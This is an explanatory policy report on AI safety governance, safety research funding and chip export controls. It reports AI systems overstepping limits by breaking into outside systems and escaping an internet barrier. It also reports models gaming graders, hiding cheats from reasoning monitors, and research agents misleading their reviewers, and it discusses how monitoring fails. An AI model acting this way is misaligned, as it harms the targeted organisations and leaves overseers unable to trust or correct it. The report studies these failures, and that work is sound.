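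In practice the arrangement may be stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests, and closer to the licensing system in Senator Schiff's bill. Large AI companies want government contracts and favorable export rules, so they would probably hesitate to release a model over officials' objections. But this influence depends on who is in office and what they care about. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but told CGTN that the government needs the power to block releases that threaten national security.

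Government testing in the last month before release also comes too late for some failures that companies disclosed in 2026, because the models did the damage during the developer's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

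### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers training as well as release. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

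*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed deadlines with the companies in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

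| Layer | What each company commits to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
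| Board committee | Oversee the other layers through independent directors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies only have to hire an auditor by the deadline, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because auditors will start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for their controls. Each company will write its own standards.

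The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed. Those practices had not prevented the summer's incidents. The model behind the Hugging Face attack got past an internal barrier that OpenAI had built to keep it off the internet.

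Still, the accord could become more binding than it was meant to be. A large developer that copied the accord's controls into its published safety framework would have to follow them or risk a fine under California's SB 53. The accord also leaves room for Congress to turn the controls into law later. Its coverage is a harder problem, because neither Microsoft, Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed it.

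The external auditor is probably the most valuable of the four layers, because the company appoints its own examiners in the other three. Anthropic's work with the evaluator METR is the best indication so far of what an outsider can find.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports present the company's case that its models will not cause a catastrophe. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but cut nothing, and METR did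 not change its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

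The reasons for the low rating matter more than the rating itself. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that safety disappears as models improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them. Monitoring that reliably caught bad behaviour might provide assurance for several generations of models.

In May, METR (2026) had already agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but rejected the company's evidence for it. Part of that evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of the model.

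By November METR could see far more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company had begun giving a METR team the same kind of access as its employees. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic and METR, a well-informed outsider, could not agree on whether the models had crossed it, and a threshold works as a warning only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it.

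Greater access has also made METR's work harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would speed up the race. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they mattered to its findings. METR could publish everything it saw in October, which was little. It saw a great deal in November, but the public had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

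An outside review can also improve a company's own work before the reviewer reports any findings. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins by its Claude models and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts that METR had requested, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

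METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risks from AI agents that work inside AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. So at least four of the accord's six signatories had dealt with an outside evaluator months before they promised to hire one.

### Who pays, who grants access and what counts as passing

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

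Gyges' last point is the strongest. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Evaluators who work at an AI company's invitation have a reason to avoid findings that would end it. METR's published criticism suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far, but an auditor that was less established or needed the income might not.

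Payment creates a similar problem, and there is good evidence of this from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

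Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as in the older Gujarat arrangement. Anthropic's criteria are better than nothing, since its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But one evaluator it names, the consulting firm Accenture, formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. Accenture is large enough not to depend on that work, though it would still lose something by publishing a damning report.

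Even an independent auditor with full access needs a standard to audit against. Accountants can compare a company's books with detailed rules, but nobody has agreed how much monitoring of AI agents is enough, or how an auditor should test it. If two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards, a company can hire the more lenient one. The start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

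California's Executive Order N-9-26 set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on remedies. Two bills in the state legislature address different parts of the problem. One of them, AB 1405, would in its 2025 version require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The register would help expose dishonest auditors, but it would not change who pays them.

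SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, is more ambitious. The state would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. This gives companies a reason to seek an audit without forcing them to, and lets specialists update the standards faster than legislators could. But certifiers could compete for customers by asking less of them, and a weak certificate would then protect a careless developer in court. The state could prevent this by rechecking some of the certified models itself, as the inspectors did in Gujarat, and withdrawing its approval from certifiers that had passed unsafe ones. It would need its own experts, with access to the models, to do so.

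## Can safety research catch up with AI capabilities?

Auditors can check only what researchers know how to measure, and nobody can yet measure reliably whether a very capable model is aligned. Safety researchers are trying to fill that gap. Their funding supports work on alignment methods, evaluations, interpretability, and monitoring that catches misbehaviour while a model is running. It also supports defensive uses of AI, such as proving that software is free of certain flaws.

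### How much money and how many people

The best current figures for private giving come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of donors. The amounts it lists add up to roughly $540 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
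| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| All others on the list | About $50 million | About $90 million |

Companies are investing $1 trillion in AI in 2026, about $550 for every $1 that donors are giving to safety. The comparison is very rough. Some grants may appear twice in the digest, Longview's full-year figure is double what it moved in the first half, and part of the money goes to policy work. The digest also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Much of the trillion dollars buys data centres, which run existing products as well as train new models. But correcting for these problems would not close the gap. Even if companies spent ten times as much on safety as donors do, total safety spending would be only about a fiftieth of the investment.

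Public funding is smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each get up to $165,000 a year through the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. The think tank IFP has proposed at least $84 million a year for a US government AI body, which is less than 5% of what private donors expect to give. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, is also small, with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single research nonprofit secured three times as much in 2025.

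About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. This count misses people who do safety research only part of the time. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimated that the safety staff of the AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

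### Getting the defence ready first

Safety research can succeed without equal funding if each protection is ready before the danger it addresses. To achieve this, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, later researchers added that delaying dangerous technologies and developing safer substitutes for them may also help.

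IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* cites a UK government assessment that AI's hacking ability doubles every four months. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI agents with eight times their present ability could evade the monitoring that companies now use. They would reach that level after three doublings, or 12 months. If better monitoring needed ten months of research and six months to install, it would be ready four months too late.

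| What changes | Agents can evade today's monitoring | Better monitoring is in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 16 | Four months without protection |
| Research takes 6 months instead of 10 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Just in time |
| Installation takes 2 months instead of 6 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Just in time |
| Hacking ability doubles every 6 months instead of 4 | Month 18 | Month 16 | Two months to spare |
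| Research takes 6 months, but ability doubles every 3 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Three months without protection |

Installing a defence four months sooner helps as much as developing it four months sooner. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange therefore wants governments and funders to plan in advance how defenders will start using a new technology. Most of the benefit disappears if the research that produces a defence also speeds up the danger.

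### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

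*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its developer's leadership. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The team trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that ignored the grader's preferences would follow the leadership's.

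They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The description of the grader therefore changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b specifically to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards what the grader was said to reward from 33 to 86 points.

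These numbers warrant caution. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so they don't represent a product that anyone uses, and the increase varied a lot between coding tests. The fake documents may also have influenced the models in ways the team did not notice. But when Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, it identified the right target each time. *Why do models task game* also finds that beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affect whether DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has already been released, games its tasks.

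Safety evaluations have graders too, so a model that has learned to satisfy graders should score well and may still behave badly when nobody is checking. If developers respond by training it to pass more tests, they may only teach it more about what testers reward. Interpretability could help. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

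### What Google learned from penalising a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) showed that reading it can catch cheating far better than watching a model's actions alone, even when a weaker model does the reading.

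In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for writing about cheating, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while language about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

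Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, and that signs of cheating correspond to actual cheats. Someone monitoring its reasoning would see 89 of those cheats. By the end, the model would cheat 126 times, but the monitor would see only 80. They would conclude that the model had improved slightly, when it was cheating more and hiding about four times as many cheats as before.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. Google concludes that developers shouldn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any product, but it is consistent with Baker and colleagues' earlier warning, and any developer can follow the advice with little effort.

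However, leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it is honest. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

### Having AI do the safety research

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that as AI begins to build itself, safety research will need automation to keep pace. Human researchers are scarce, but a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for.

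Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which resembles people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a copy worked. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which it had not been designed for. But it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

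*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on a wider range of problems. The agents had to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and power seeking, without making the models less capable. They succeeded on all ten, and the improvements carried over to a test they had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also submitted ideas. The agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, and cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

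Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. This result gives hope that each generation of models could help align the next.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains how that plan could fail even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. Capability researchers can usually test a new method by checking whether it raises a score. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they use indirect tests and then have to judge how much the results prove, which people are often bad at. Agents trained to win human approval will make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and may make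 some that no person would think to look for. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research the first sign of one might be a misaligned model in use.

Combining many results is also risky because they can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all miss the flaw when it is wrong, the chance is at least 10%. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share an assumption because they have the same training.

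The agents in both trials sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The experimenters caught the cheating partly because they knew what a valid result should look like and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

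Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It chose its problem because success had a single objective measure, and says most alignment problems are much less neat. Chen and colleagues also think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

Automation could therefore speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capability research. Suppose AI makes easily checked work ten times faster and does nothing for the rest. If 90% of capability research but only 60% of safety research is easy to check, a 100-day capability project would take 19 days, while a 100-day safety project would take 46. Such a speedup may not have happened everywhere yet, since Google reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research as a whole.

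Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check. Neither method is ready. People haven't mastered the hard judgements either, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed. For now, it makes sense to use automated researchers on well-defined failures, which would give experienced people more time for the rest.

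Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because an agent that raises a model's safety score may have taught the model to recognise the test. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested, which is a good precaution but works only if they can measure that awareness.

### Does the money help?

Critics of safety research object that much of it makes AI easier to sell, which brings in more investment and speeds up the race. They have a point. A bank will hesitate to buy an assistant that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in an email, so fixing these two failures opens new markets. Both were among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, and the agents that fixed them could also work on capabilities.

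But this is a reason to choose projects carefully rather than to stop funding them. Companies will pay to make their products reliable whatever donors do. They have much less commercial reason to find out whether a model seeks power or pleases its grader, since the answer may delay a release. Donors and governments can concentrate on that kind of work. This research could also slow the race, because companies that can see the danger clearly have more reason to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety also makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

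Others doubt that funding is the main constraint on safety research. Private giving may more than triple in 2026, but the number of experienced researchers can't grow that fast. Training fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year, more than three times the number of full-time technical researchers in 2025, and these graduates will need supervision. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which covers 323 events since 2005, finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. If transformative systems are only a year or two away, a grant that takes three years to produce results will produce them too late.

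Funders can now buy AI labour much faster than they can train people. At $22 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 4.5 million hours, or some 2,500 years of full-time work. The difficulty is finding enough useful work for the agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) suggests that the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Extra money would therefore do the most good paying people to design and attack those evaluations.

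Researchers outside AI companies also need access to unreleased models, and funding may not be enough to get it. Højmark and colleagues could show how o3 changed during training only because OpenAI took part and supplied the intermediate versions.

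## Can control of computing power slow or steer AI?

One way to give safety research more time is to limit the computing power, or compute, that AI developers can use. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and officials can count them, stop shipments and inspect the buildings that house them. Because few companies design these chips, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* could estimate the world's total capacity designer by designer. That capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

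AI also improves because researchers learn to get more out of the same compute. If their methods become three times as efficient each year, the gains from efficiency and growing capacity together are tenfold every year. If governments froze the world's supply of AI chips, a tenfold gain would take 25 months instead of 12. Progress would probably slow even more, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Controls that cover only one country, or only slow the growth in supply, would slow progress less.

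### From lithography machines to data centres

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. A factory uses them to make a chip's logic, the part that calculates. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic, and a packaging plant joins the two. The finished chips go into servers, and thousands of servers fill a data centre. The table shows where governments can intervene. Most of its last column comes from Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

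| Step | Leading companies | What governments can restrict | China's own alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Sales of advanced machines | No advanced machines likely until after 2030 |
| Making and packaging the logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | Whose designs the factory makes | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Memory sales | Enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 |
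| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Sales of finished chips | Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300 |
| Data centres | Cloud companies in many countries | Who may rent the chips | Large sites with weaker chips |

Controls on lithography machines are the hardest to evade, because only one company makes the most advanced ones and they are too large to smuggle easily. But the controls work slowly, since factories keep using the machines they already have. A ban on renting chips can take effect within days, but a banned customer can rent through another company.

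Advance warning weakens any of these controls. Before the US restricted memory sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026.

### Licences, reports, customer checks and location

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to China. The department has both tightened and loosened its policy. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters must show that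 the computing power of these exports won't exceed half of what they ship to US customers. That limit still allows large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Reporting thresholds, such as California's 10²⁶ training operations, don't stop anyone from training a model. They tell officials which companies to watch.

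Cloud companies can check who their customers are, as banks do. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says the January rule requires Chinese buyers to vet anyone who will use the chips remotely and keep out groups on US blacklists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government can't know how Chinese companies use American chips or get around its rules. The January rule leaves the checking to the buyer, who has little reason to turn customers away.

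Timing a chip's replies can also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing would take about 45 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore, counting the time for the server's message to arrive. The test would reveal that someone had moved a chip, or at least that it had stopped responding. But it can't show who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Singapore.

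### The November rule and the defence bill

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the US has since 2023 required licences for chip shipments to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as well, and the Commerce Department had to restate this in May 2026. But Chinese developers could rent chips from foreign data centres instead of importing them. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this.

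According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies they own. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, and linked data centres count as one. Under the January rule, a chip had to stay below 21,000 units to qualify for case-by-case review, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The new limit equals about 570 of the fastest chips that could qualify for that review.

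Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already provide too much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can yet measure the rule's full effect. The rule's weak point is the word "knows", because a Chinese customer can use a local company to hide its identity.

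Congress may go further and ban some chip sales to China by law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The administration already bars these sales, but a law would stop it from later allowing them, as it did with the H200.

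Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, names the other two bills as the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chip-making machines. As of 4 December, none of the three was law.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

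Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site's capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They think two other Chinese sites match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

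Even 7% is enough to train a powerful model. If each site ran all its chips on one job at 40% of their top speed, Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days and Horinger in about five weeks. A data centre at the November rule's limit would need more than ten years. China's shortage therefore matters most for the largest models, for experiments, and for serving many customers at once.

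Losing rented chips could slow some developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Faisal (2026) points out in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers.

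Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November date for GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, so chip controls aren't the only cause of Chinese delays. Chip shortages also encourage companies to make their models more efficient. Z.AI instead released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let the model match others about three to four times as large.

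Huawei's chips soften the effect of the controls but can't yet replace Nvidia's. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. But DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

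The controls hold back only one side of the race. A longer lead can make a race safer, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the November rule doesn't require American companies to use their lead for safety work, so they could use all of it to develop AI faster.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chips also reach China illegally. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that such chips reached universities on a US blacklist.

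The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, the same month that American and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed its head. The Justice Department then took over. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had been unaware of any diversion through Megaspeed.

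The investigators have already taken more than two years, long enough for several generations of AI models. Even a small leak matters. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. That is less than half a percent of the chips Nvidia will produce in 2026, but it equals about three quarters of Horinger's computing power.

Illegal access to chips may also help explain why Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Huang disagrees. If Kratsios is right, we can infer little from Kimi K3 about what a Chinese company could do under effective controls.

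### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years. It will need a tenth as many operations, 10²⁵, after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3).

A common estimate of algorithmic progress in LLMs is threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources whose figures all fall between about three and four times a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), derives its figure from the falling price of running open models, which is only indirect evidence about training.

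More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little compute later developers need to match a capability level that others have already reached. Its figure depends partly on the weights its author chose for different levels.

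| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a 10²⁶ capability needs only 10²⁵ | Operations it needs after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 times | 20 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times (upper part of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 7 months | 2.2 × 10²³ |

Lawmakers should therefore expect a fixed threshold to become ten times too high within one or two years, and possibly sooner. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is within that period. The November rule has the same problem. By late 2028, a data centre just under the rule's limit could reproduce today's 10²⁶ capability in under six weeks if the yearly gain is tenfold, but would still need about 14 months if it is threefold.

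Officials could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more developers, including some that pose little danger. Whether the threshold should fall or rise also depends on its purpose. It has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to cover models with a particular dangerous skill, but it has to rise if it is meant to cover only the few leading companies, because their training runs keep growing.

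Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If some of that data consists of answers from stronger models, safeguards against distillation would also make compute thresholds last longer.

### Local votes against data centres

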